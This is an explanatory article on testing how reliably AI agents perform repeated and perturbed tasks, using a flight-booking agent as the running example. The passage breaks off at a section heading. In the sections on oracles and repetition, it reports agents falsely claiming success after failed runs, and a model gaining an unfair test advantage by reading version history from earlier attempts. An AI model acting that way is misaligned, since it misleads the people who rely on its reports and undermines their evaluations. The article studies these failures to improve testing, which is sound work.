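# Testing the reliability of AI agents: repetition, input reordering, tool removal, fault injection, budget exhaustion and partial execution

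## What does a reliability test of an agent consist of?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next step until it stops. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a search, a database query or a payment. The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, passes on tool calls, enforces limits and records what happens. A run is one complete attempt at one task, and its trajectory is the ordered record of what the agent did. Reliability testing means running an agent many times, often under deliberately worsened conditions, to learn whether people can depend on it for a task it has completed once.

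Suppose an agent books flights with five tools: search flights, hold a seat, charge a card, confirm the booking and email the itinerary. A customer wants the cheapest flight from London to Paris and will pay no more than £120. If all goes well, the agent calls each tool once, in that order, and stops. The search changes nothing outside the agent, but the other four calls have side effects, meaning that they change things outside it, namely a seat, a card balance, a booking record and an inbox. Because of these side effects, a run that goes wrong can leave the customer worse off than no run at all.

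If the agent books the right flight on the first attempt, that is only weak evidence that it will do so on the second. A language model's output depends partly on chance, so the same request can produce a different trajectory, and because each step builds on the results of earlier ones, a small error near the start can spoil the rest. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Testers write the probability that all k runs succeed as pass^k. A single run of that agent would most likely succeed, giving the tester no sign that it often fails.

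A reliability test measures the model and its harness together. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions. For testing purposes, the same model becomes a different agent when it runs in a harness that automatically retries failed calls.

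### Capability and reliability

An agent is reliable if it consistently does the tasks it is capable of and fails acceptably when it cannot do a task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as independent of capability, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be very reliable within its limits. An average success rate does not separate the two. An agent that always fails on the same fifth of its tasks and one that fails on any task one time in five both score 80%, but only the first agent's owner can avoid the failures by withholding those tasks. The average also gives a formatting error the same weight as a deleted file.

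Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency (similar behaviour on repeated runs), robustness (stable performance when conditions change), predictability (confidence that matches results) and safety (here meaning only that failures do limited damage). Anthropic separates capability tests, which start with tasks the agent mostly fails, from regression tests, which it should pass nearly every time. A task can move from the first set to the second once the agent has mastered it.

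*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires a reliability figure to come with a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope (the users, inputs and tools for which the claim is supposed to hold) and evidence. Calling the booking agent "95% reliable" means little until someone has decided whether an honest "I could not book this" counts as a failure, and whether the 95% includes days when the payment service is slow. A new model, prompt or tool may also invalidate the evidence testers gathered on the old configuration.

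Pan and colleagues would count it as reliable behaviour when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or hands over to a person. This seems right for a single run, but an agent that always abstained would never fail by this standard, even though it completed no tasks. A tester therefore has to report the share of tasks completed alongside the share of acceptable refusals.

### Fault, error and failure

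*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard engineering definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and many errors disappear before they reach anyone outside the system.

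The chain continues from one system to the next, because the failure of a component is a fault for whatever depends on it. Suppose the payment service takes the customer's money but its reply never arrives. The payment service has failed, which is an external fault for the booking agent. The error is the false entry in the agent's working record, which shows the card as uncharged. If the agent sends the charge again and the service processes it, the customer pays twice, and that is the agent's failure. If the service detects that the second request is a repeat and ignores it, the error never reaches the customer.

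A tester therefore introduces a fault and checks whether a failure follows. The trajectory helps to locate the error in between, which is useful for repairing the agent but not needed to decide whether it passed the test.

Two more distinctions that Avižienis and colleagues make in the same work also apply to agents. They separate failures that come with a warning from unsignalled failures, which are harder to deal with because nobody knows to respond. They also describe systems that fail only in specified ways and to an acceptable extent. For the booking agent, an acceptable failure might be to stop, release the seat, leave the card uncharged and tell the customer that there is no booking. Charging the card and then stopping with the same message would not be acceptable.

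### The five parts

A test that deliberately changes something, or perturbation test, has five parts:

- a baseline, which is the same task run with nothing changed;
- one change, or perturbation, to the input, the tools, the budget or the course of the run;
- an expectation, stated before anyone looks at the results;
- an oracle, meaning the rule or program that decides whether a run ended correctly;
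- a measure, which turns many verdicts into a number.

If the booking agent succeeds in 70 of 100 runs with a slow search tool, a tester without a baseline cannot tell whether the slowness caused 20 of the failures or none. The test makes only one change because a tester who slows the search and shuffles its results at the same time cannot tell which caused the additional failures. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the model version, the prompt, the flights in the test database and the price limit.

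Expectations come in three kinds. When a change should make no difference, the agent should produce the same result. When a change makes the task impossible, the best possible outcome is an acceptable failure. The third kind concerns side effects, and requires each intended one to happen exactly once. Writing the expectation down before the test matters most for the second kind, because afterwards almost any way of giving up can look reasonable.

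For the measure, Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under the perturbation by accuracy at baseline, and cap the ratio at 1:

R = min(perturbed accuracy ÷ baseline accuracy, 1)

If the agent succeeds in 90 of 100 baseline runs and 72 of 100 runs with timeouts, R is 0.8. The ratio is simple and makes agents of different strength comparable. However, an agent that succeeds in 20% of runs with or without timeouts has an R of 1, so the baseline has to be reported alongside R. R also only suits tests in which the agent can still succeed. If the confirm tool is removed, no run can produce a booking, so R is zero however sensibly the agent behaves. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest a measure for injected failures that works better in such tests, namely the proportion of failures that the agent handles appropriately, for instance by retrying, switching tools or explaining the problem to the user.

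### Why the oracle should read the final state

An oracle that reads the agent's last message is the easiest to build, but it is a poor one. Anthropic's guide illustrates this with a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success after failing a task. It examined 9,876 published trajectories, from eight model families, on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the final state of the system with the correct one. Agents claimed success in 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (36%). The share was 45% for airline tasks and 48% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani treats the telecom contrast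 as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain and 15 cases. The labels came from matching phrases in the agents' closing messages, and they agreed with a human reader on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

A second language model is not much help as the judge. Advani tested five, with various instructions, on telling false successes from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, none scored above 0.65, even when given the full specification of the correct outcome. The judges tended to accept a run as successful when the agent ended with confident language.

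Newer models may do better, but the figures from *CodeActionBench* (2026) can't be compared directly with Advani's. This benchmark, in which agents write code to control a robot, checked each success claim with a separate program. The model Astra was right in 54 of 55 claims, and Anthropic's Opus in 36 of 37 with one harness and 30 of 34 with another. These figures give the share of success claims that were true, whereas Advani gives the share of failures that agents claimed as successes. If every successful run in Advani's collection also ended with a claim of success, about 93% of the claims there were true as well. A high share of true claims should not reassure a tester much, because the false claims all come from failed runs, which the test is meant to find.

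Relying on the agent's reports can also lose good work. In one arm of an experiment in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the harness required the model to emit status markers as it worked. 22.7% of the runs ended because a marker was missing, typically before the work was finished, while only 1.6% ended because the model claimed completion too early. The paper concludes that a model's own report is useful for diagnosis but unsafe to rely on alone when the harness can establish the same fact from events it has recorded itself.

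For the booking agent, the oracle is a short program that runs after the agent has stopped. In the baseline, it passes a run only if there is exactly one confirmed booking, on the cheapest flight within the limit, with one charge for the right fare, one itinerary email and no seat still on hold. It has to check all of these, because a program that read only the booking table would pass a run in which the agent had charged the card twice.

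The final state doesn't always show whether an agent took its steps in the right order. An agent that charges the card before holding the seat leaves the same records as a careful one if the seat happens to still be free. Cao, Driouich and Thomas call this "corrupt success". According to Advani, they found procedural violations in 27 to 78% of the successes that an earlier version of the benchmark had reported. Where the order of steps matters, the oracle also needs a rule about the trajectory.

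The oracle can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a tau2-bench task about booking a flight because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the one the test required. Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for each task, a known correct outcome that passes every check. It also warns that when a capable model scores zero over many runs, the cause is more likely to be a broken task than a lack of ability.

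### Two borrowed traditions

Software engineers were testing programs by changing their inputs and breaking their parts long before language models existed. *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), introduced a method for testing programs without an oracle, which is a practical way to tell whether an output is correct. For example, if a program claims to have found the shortest path between two points in a large network, nobody can easily check the answer. But a tester can swap the start and the end and run the program again. If every link works in both directions, the two distances must be equal, so a difference reveals a bug even when the correct distance is unknown. If some links are one-way, a difference doesn't prove there is a bug, so the tester has to be sure that the expected relation really holds.

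Chen and colleagues also wanted to learn more from tests that had passed. One of their examples is a faulty program that looks up a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly returns position 6 for 25 but fails to find the neighbours, 18 and 40, because it skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of the list. Unlike these programs, an agent can give different results on two runs when nothing has changed, so a single mismatch proves little and the tester has to compare rates.

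Chaos engineering came from Netflix, which publicly described its tools in 2011, according to *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025). The best known tool, Chaos Monkey, shut down randomly chosen virtual machines that were serving real customers. It ran during working hours so that engineers were there to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) later set out the method. Engineers pick a measure of normal service, which for Netflix was the number of videos users start each second. They predict that it will hold steady, cause a fault for one group of users but not another, and check whether the measure differs between the groups. In one hypothetical case, the service that records where a viewer stopped watching fails, and films should still play, but from the beginning.

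In an agent test, the baseline serves as the control group. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short public statement of the method, recommends measuring a system's external behaviour to check that it works, rather than examining how it works. This also applies to agents. The recommendation to experiment on live traffic suits agents less well, because an agent might charge a customer's card twice, which is more serious than a film restarting and wasting a minute of a viewer's time. It is safer to begin with test copies of the airline and the payment service.

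### The six tests

The table applies the three kinds of expectation to six tests. One test can involve more than one kind. For example, if the call that charges the card times out, the customer should still get the booking and pay only once.

| Test | What changes | In the booking example | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | The same request, again and again | Same result |
| Input reordering | The order of the inputs, but not their content | The search lists the same flights in another order | Same result |
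| Tool removal | One tool is missing | The agent has no confirm tool | Acceptable failure, or the same result if another route exists |
| Fault injection | A tool times out, returns an error or returns wrong data | The search times out | Same result if a retry can clear the fault, otherwise acceptable failure |
| Budget exhaustion | The limit on steps, tokens, money, time or tool calls is too low | The steps run out after the hold | Acceptable failure |
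| Partial execution | The run stops after some side effects and before the rest | The harness crashes between the charge and the confirmation | No lost or duplicated side effects |

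## How many times must the same test be repeated?

The number of times a tester must repeat a test depends on the claim the results must support. Five or ten runs of each task will expose many of the tasks that an agent completes only some of the time. A tester needs about 300 runs without a failure to claim that the booking agent fails in fewer than 1% of runs.

Repeating the unchanged task also supplies the baseline for the other five tests.

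### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, so in theory the same request should always produce the same text.

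In practice it often doesn't. Computers round fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a graphics chip that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time. The popular explanation, that these chips do many sums at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, therefore does not fully explain the differences.

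The lab's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), is that server load varies. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a different batch size changes how the chip splits up its sums, and therefore how it rounds them. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

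Thinking Machines Lab published replacement routines that do sums in the same way whatever the batch size, and the SGLang serving software now has a deterministic mode that builds on them. These help people who run open models on their own machines to reproduce bugs. They do much less to show that an agent is reliable. A deterministic booking agent will repeat its success on one exact request but may still fail when the next customer words it differently.

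The agent's environment varies too. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes tests in which several models, given the same prompts, chose .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. Another test was meant to show which cloud provider an agent chooses by default. The user account happened to be named "azureuser", which appeared in every file path, and the agent picked Microsoft's own service, Azure. Microsoft could not tell whether the name had influenced the choice. Harnesses also update themselves, sometimes without notice, so a team may be testing a different agent on Thursday than it did on Tuesday. Microsoft advises testers to keep software versions fixed, use neutral names and record the whole environment with each result.

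When an agent has to talk to a customer, testers often use a second language model to play the customer, and this model words its messages differently each time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of tau2-bench, uses this variation deliberately. Its simulated customers have fixed instructions and its database always gives the same response to the same call, so only the conversation varies. A reliable agent should reach the same final state in every conversation. However, the simulated customer may cause some failures itself, for example by not mentioning the price limit.

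Testers should also clear whatever earlier runs have left behind, since it adds variation to the results. Anthropic found that in some internal tests its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from previous attempts. Leftovers can also cause failures. If run 12 of the booking agent leaves the last cheap seat on hold, run 13 can't book it. The harness therefore has to restore the test database before every run, because all the calculations below assume that the runs are independent of each other.

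### How far a single run can mislead

Many published scores come from running an agent once on each task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much such scores depend on luck. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software projects, where automated tests check whether the agent's fix works. They combined three models with two harnesses to make six agents, and ran each agent ten times on every task at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs.

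For the same agent at the same temperature, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Devstral-2 had the widest gap, solving 60.6% of the tasks in its worst run and 66.6% in its best. Anyone who saw only those two scores might have mistaken the difference for an improvement to the agent.

That six-point gap occurred at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to 0 never reduced the variation between scores and sometimes increased it. Lowering the temperature could also make an agent worse. With one of the harnesses, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at temperature 0.

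The runs diverged very early. For DeepSWE-preview, the first difference between two runs typically came at the fifth token at the normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. Most of these differences in wording probably don't matter, but some do. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B's reasoning about a bug in the web framework Django was identical for the first 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", looked in a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check the Django source code", looked through a whole folder and fixed the bug.

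These figures are averages over 500 tasks, so lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out. If the results on different tasks are independent, scores on a set of 50 similar tasks would vary about three times as much. But scores vary less as they approach 100%, and the best agent here solved only about 64% of the tasks, while Anthropic reports scores above 80% for newer models on the same set.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

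The average success rate estimates the probability that a single run succeeds. For k attempts at the same task, testers use pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all succeed.

pass@k suits work in which someone can check several attempts and keep a good one. A programmer can ask for five versions of a patch, run the tests on each and throw four away. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every attempt counts. The booking agent belongs in this group, since each attempt spends a customer's money.

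Suppose a tester runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimates for that task are:

pass^k = C(c,k) ÷ C(n,k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) ÷ C(n,k)

The formula for pass^k calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If the booking agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, there are 56 ways to choose three runs and 20 ways to choose three successes, so pass^3 is 20/56, or about 0.36.

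Cubing the observed success rate of 0.75 gives 0.42, which is too high on average because cubing allows the same successful run to count two or three times in one group. The error shrinks as the number of runs grows. With 60 successes in 80 runs, the formula gives 0.417 and the cube gives 0.422. Cubing was correct in Anthropic's example because 75% was the agent's true success rate, not an estimate from a few runs.

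The same eight runs give a pass@3 of exactly 1, because only two of them failed, so any three must include a success. The agent can still fail three times in a row. If its true success rate is 75%, this will happen in about one of every 64 sets of three runs, and eight runs are too few to show it.

To calculate pass^k for a whole set of tasks, the tester works it out for each task and then takes the average. Of the two agents from the previous section that both score 80%, the one that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of 0.8 to the fifth power, or 0.33, while the one that always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails the remaining one has a pass^5 of 0.80. Averaging the success rates first and then raising the result to the fifth power would hide this difference, because it gives 0.33 for both.

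Real agents fall somewhere in between. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had succeeded 61% of the time on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have had a core of tasks that it almost always completed.

Bjarnason and colleagues found the same pattern in models newer than GPT-4o. Devstral-2 with one harness had a success rate of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5, here 27%, is the share of tasks on which five runs would include both successes and failures. DeepSWE-preview with the other harness had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so five runs would give mixed results on 37% of tasks.

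*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate. If an agent has just completed a task from the test set, this ratio is the chance that it will also succeed on its next two attempts at that task. A buyer might want to know this after a successful demonstration. The same calculation with pass^5 gives the chance that the next four attempts all succeed, which is 77% for Devstral-2 and 45% for DeepSWE-preview.

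No number of repeats will make up for a weak oracle. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately without doing anything had a pass^k of 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, for any k. In some of these tasks the right response is to refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the oracle only checked that the database was unchanged. A do-nothing agent is worth running on any new set of tasks to see which ones it passes. If the London to Paris customer's limit is £50 and no flight is that cheap, the oracle should also check that the booking agent searched and told the customer what it found.

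### Measuring consistency apart from success

pass^k mixes two properties, because an agent can have a low pass^k either by failing most of the time or by being erratic. Rabanser and colleagues measure only how erratic it is. For each task they take the share of successful runs, p, and calculate:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula is 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, where p is the probability of success, p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no result, and 0.25 is the maximum of that variance. The agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.36, and the agent that always fails on the same fifth of its tasks and always succeeds on the rest scores 1. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the score is only useful alongside a success rate.

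An earlier preprint contained a mistake in this calculation, so anyone using the score should take it from the 2026 conference version.

The corrected score still runs too high when there are few runs per task. An agent that succeeds half the time on a task should score 0, but in five runs the closest it can get is two or three successes, which scores 0.04. It will sometimes have one or four successes, which scores 0.36, and occasionally none or five, which scores 1. The average over many such tasks is 0.2. In general, the score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average, where p is the agent's true success rate and K is the number of runs per task, so testers shouldn't compare a score from five runs with a score from 20.

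Comparing pairs of runs removes this bias. The tester calculates the share of pairs with the same result, doubles it and subtracts 1. With three successes in five runs, 4 of the 10 possible pairs agree, which gives −0.2. A negative score is meaningless for a single task, but the average over many tasks is unbiased. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and used the uncorrected formula, so their published consistency scores are probably somewhat too high. This strengthens their finding that outcome consistency was low for every model they tested.

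### How many clean runs a claim needs

Twenty runs without a failure are too few to show that the booking agent almost never fails. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power n, which is still 82% for 20 runs. Even if it failed once in ten attempts, it would have a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure.

The chance for the agent with a 1% failure rate drops below 5% only at the 299th run. After 299 clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The same calculation gives a limit for any number of clean runs:

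| Clean runs, no failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

A tester who is willing to accept one failure needs 473 runs to make the same claim about a 1% failure rate, and has to choose that plan before starting. A tester who planned 299 clean runs and sees a failure at run 250 can't legitimately keep going until the results look good again. If the team repairs the agent after the failure, the count returns to zero, because the earlier runs tested a different agent. Discarding a failed run as a "glitch" is also risky, because the run counts if the customer would have experienced the glitch.

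When failures are more common, the tester can report a range instead. If the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 49% to 94%. With 90 successes in 100 runs, it narrows to about 83% to 94%.

The limit should be lower for failures that do more harm. With 10,000 bookings a month, a 1% failure rate means 100 failed bookings. This may be tolerable if the agent stops and apologises, but not if it charges 100 people twice. The oracle can count double charges separately from other failures. If 299 runs include 15 honest refusals and no double charges, the tester can still claim with 95% confidence that double charges occur in fewer than 1% of runs.

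### More runs do not replace more tasks

These limits apply only to the task that the tester repeated. After 299 clean runs of the London to Paris request, the tester still knows very little about how the agent would handle a return trip with a child, or a choice between two flights that cost the same.

The uncertainty in an average score has one part that comes from the choice of tasks and another that comes from luck within each task. With T tasks and K runs of each, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured average and the true one) follows from:

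(standard error)² = v/T + (m(1 − m) − v)/(T × K)

Here m is the average success rate, and v is the variance of the success rates across tasks. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term. Suppose m is 0.8 and v is 0.08, which is halfway between the values for an agent that is equally good at every task and one that always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. Ten runs of each of 10 tasks give a standard error of 9.4 percentage points. One run of each of 100 tasks uses the same number of runs and gives a standard error of 4.0 points. Running each of the original 10 tasks 1,000 times would still give a standard error of 8.9 points.

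A tester who needs only the average score should spread a fixed number of runs over as many tasks as possible. But one run per task can't distinguish an agent that is erratic on every task from one that always fails the same tasks. Estimating pass^5 takes at least five runs of each task, and with exactly five, the estimate for each task can only be 0 or 1. Detecting a difference between two conditions requires a separate calculation of the number of tasks and runs, which comes up again in the design of a whole suite.

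Repeated runs can also help find faulty tasks. Yao and colleagues ran each of their retail tasks more than 40 times with an early agent and inspected every task that it rarely or never completed. This method only catches faults that inspectors recognise. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues later found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, accuracy rose for all agents, but consistency did not reliably improve. This is not surprising, because an agent that always acts correctly but is graded against a wrong answer key fails every time, which counts as perfect consistency.

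### Does the agent take the same path?

Two runs can end in the same state after different sequences of calls. Yagubyan (2026) proposes three measures of this variation in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*

Tool-sequence similarity compares the order of the tools in two runs. It counts the insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. Argument consistency compares what the agent passed to the tools. At each step, it divides the number of arguments identical in both runs by the number of distinct arguments that appear in either. If two searches have four arguments each and differ only in the date, they share three of five distinct arguments, which gives 0.6. The divergence point is the first step at which the runs differ.

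Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools always gave the same response to the same call, and the temperature was 1. Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87, and argument consistency averaged 0.69. The final messages were identical in fewer than 5% of cases, so a test that compares their text would fail nearly every time. Argument consistency was 0.52 for vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", and 0.72 for clear ones. Vagueness affected consistency more than the choice of model did.

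Yagubyan also found that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps, and suggests monitoring only those steps in live use. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, which left few later steps where runs could diverge. For the booking agent, monitoring only the search and the hold would miss every mistake with the customer's card.

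Agents that followed similar tool sequences across runs were also right more often. Where similarity was at least 0.90, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% where it was lower. Argument consistency had no significant link with correctness. Yagubyan concludes that a tester can use the similarity of tool sequences as a sign of reliability without knowing the correct answers. But the rule for judging correctness checked whether the agent had called the required tools, so part of the link was built into the measurement. An agent that makes the same mistake every time would also have a similarity of 1.

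The booking agent shows what these measures miss. Its normal sequence is search, hold, charge, confirm and email. Some variations compare with it as follows:

| Variation | Tool-sequence similarity | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Searches twice | 0.83 | None |
| Charges twice | 0.83 | The customer pays double |
| Leaves out the email | 0.80 | The customer has no itinerary |
| Charges before holding the seat | 0.60 | The customer may pay for a seat that is gone |

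A harmless second search and a second charge get the same score. Yagubyan acknowledges a different weakness in argument consistency, which is that it compares the runs step by step. The extra search shifts every later call by one step, so argument consistency falls to 0.2 even though the agent passed the same arguments to every tool. This misalignment must account for some of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69. Averaging over all arguments also gives the wording of an email the same weight as the amount of a charge.

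Rabanser and colleagues measure paths by both the mix of actions in a run and their order. They found that agents were much more consistent in the mix than in the order, a pattern they call "what but not when". Some of this difference is expected because swapping two actions changes only the order, while adding or dropping one changes both. They also score how much the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs of the same task, because an agent that sometimes uses 50 times as many tokens as usual is hard to budget for even if it always succeeds.

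Variation in an agent's path matters mostly when the steps have side effects. The booking agent can search once or four times, in any order of dates, with no harm beyond the added cost. Varied paths can also help, since an agent that can take several routes may get around an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designer didn't think of.

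The path matters when the agent changes things outside itself, or when a rule governs how it must proceed, such as getting a customer's consent before processing a return. Variation in the path also makes it harder for auditors to understand what the agent did and for engineers to undo it.

A sensible test for the booking agent therefore doesn't restrict the searches, but requires the agent to hold the seat before charging the card, charge once, confirm after the charge and send one email at the end. The tester checks these conditions in every trajectory and reports the share of runs that broke any of them, including runs in which the customer got the right flight.

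## Does the result survive a change in the order of the inputs?

A repetition test cannot reveal a weakness that depends on the order of the inputs, because every run uses the same order. Suppose the search tool lists flights from cheapest to most expensive, and the booking agent always takes the first one. It will pass 299 runs out of 299. If the airline then starts to list flights by departure time, the agent will book the earliest flight, even if a later one costs half as much.

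An order test gives the agent the same inputs in several orders and checks whether the results differ. It is easy to build because the tester only has to shuffle existing inputs. The hard parts are making sure that the new order leaves the task unchanged and distinguishing the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs.

### When order carries meaning

A tester can reorder many kinds of input to an agent, but for each kind, the order is sometimes part of the task.

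| What the tester reorders | Order carries no meaning if | Order matters if |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints in the request | Each one rules flights in or out on its own | One step uses the result of another |
| Fields in a tool's response | Each field has a name | The response is a sequence, such as the legs of a journey |
| Tools in the list shown to the model | Nothing in the instructions refers to their order | The instructions say to try the tools from the top down |
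| Retrieved documents | They have equal standing, or carry dates | They are undated and later ones replace earlier ones |
| Attached files | The request refers to them by name | The request says "the first file is my passport" |
| Results of parallel calls | The calls only read data, and each result has a label | One call changes what another one reads |

A tester can catch many of these cases by checking the request for words such as "first", "then", "above" and "the rest", and can settle others by checking the tool's documentation. In JSON, the format in which many tools reply, the named fields of an object have no order, but the items of a list do. A tester can therefore always reorder the price and departure time fields within one flight, but not the two legs of a connecting journey.

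If a search tool is described as returning the cheapest flights first, an agent that takes the top result is behaving sensibly. Shuffling the flights without changing that description gives the agent false information, which is a different test. Testers need to remove the claim about ordering from the description in both the baseline and the shuffled runs.

The most dependable check is a short program that computes the correct answer from the data. The tester runs it on the original and shuffled versions, and discards the shuffled version if the answers differ. The program should also check for ties. If two flights tie at £62, an agent may reasonably take whichever comes first, so the program has to accept both or the request has to include a rule for choosing.

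### Requiring an equivalent final state

Testers can judge the results using metamorphic testing, which the first section introduced with the shortest-path example. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) calls the original the source input and the changed version the follow-up input. In an example from the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a program labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. If the tester changes "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", the label should stay the same.

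Comparing outputs like this doesn't suit agents, because two successful runs can take different paths and end with different messages. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) therefore defines the relation by the state the agent leaves the outside system in. The tester starts both runs from the same state, changes only the request, and requires equivalent final states. For the booking agent, the final states must match on every point that the baseline oracle checks, such as the flight and the charges. The booking reference, the time of the charge and the wording of the email may differ.

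Gupta's formula is weaker than this, since it only requires the oracle to give both final states the same verdict. If the agent charges the card twice with one input order and books nothing with the other, it has failed both times, so the verdicts match and the relation holds. Comparing the states themselves would reveal the difference.

Two runs can end in the same state and both be wrong. In a test database, the tester knows the right flight, so the oracle can check each run directly and the order test only needs to compare pass rates between orderings. Comparing end states is more useful with live search results, where nobody has worked out the right answer in advance.

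Now suppose the search returns four flights:

| Price | Arrives |
|---|---|
| £62 | 14:10 |
| £88 | 10:40 |
| £95 | 11:30 |
| £131 | 09:50 |

The customer writes: "Keep only the flights that arrive before noon. Keep only the flights that cost £120 or less. Book the cheapest one left." Swapping the first two sentences doesn't change which flights are left, because each sentence tests a flight without comparing it to other flights. The agent should therefore book the £88 flight in either order.

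Another customer writes: "Keep only the flights that arrive before noon. Keep only the cheapest flight. Book whatever is left." This also leads to the £88 flight. If the first two sentences are swapped, the agent first keeps only the £62 flight, then has to drop it because it arrives at 14:10. It has nothing left to book and should say so. A tester who assumed the swap was harmless would count an agent that did this as unreliable.

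Everyday wording is less clear. Most people would probably take "Book the cheapest flight. I have to arrive before noon." as a request for the £88 flight, whichever sentence comes first. If people who read both versions disagree about what the customer wants, the tester should leave that permutation out.

A relation can also require the result to change. If the customer sees a list of flights and writes "book the first one", reversing the list should lead to a different booking. The test should include a few such cases, because an agent that always ignored order would pass all the others.

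### Why order affects a language model

A language model processes its input as one sequence of tokens, and each token's position is part of the calculation. In most current models, the calculation for each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the input describes two tools, such a model can use the first description when processing the second, but not the reverse.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of tool order inside several small models by giving them a list of 15 tools in five different orders. In one of them, Qwen 3 4B, a tool's identity accounted for 17.6% of the variation in the model's internal activity, and its place in the list accounted for 3.6%.

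Early commitment is another cause. What a model has already written becomes part of the input for the next token, so once it has started to argue for the first acceptable flight, it may continue with that flight rather than start again. An agent can also commit itself through its actions. If the booking agent holds a seat on the first flight it finds below £120 before comparing the rest, the hold stays in place until the agent releases it.

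*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) cites two groups of researchers who found in 2024 that the order of the options in multiple-choice questions affected models' answers. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found a similar effect in the choice of tools. When GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B had two tools with the same function, description and arguments, they used the first one more often.

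### Choosing from a list of tools

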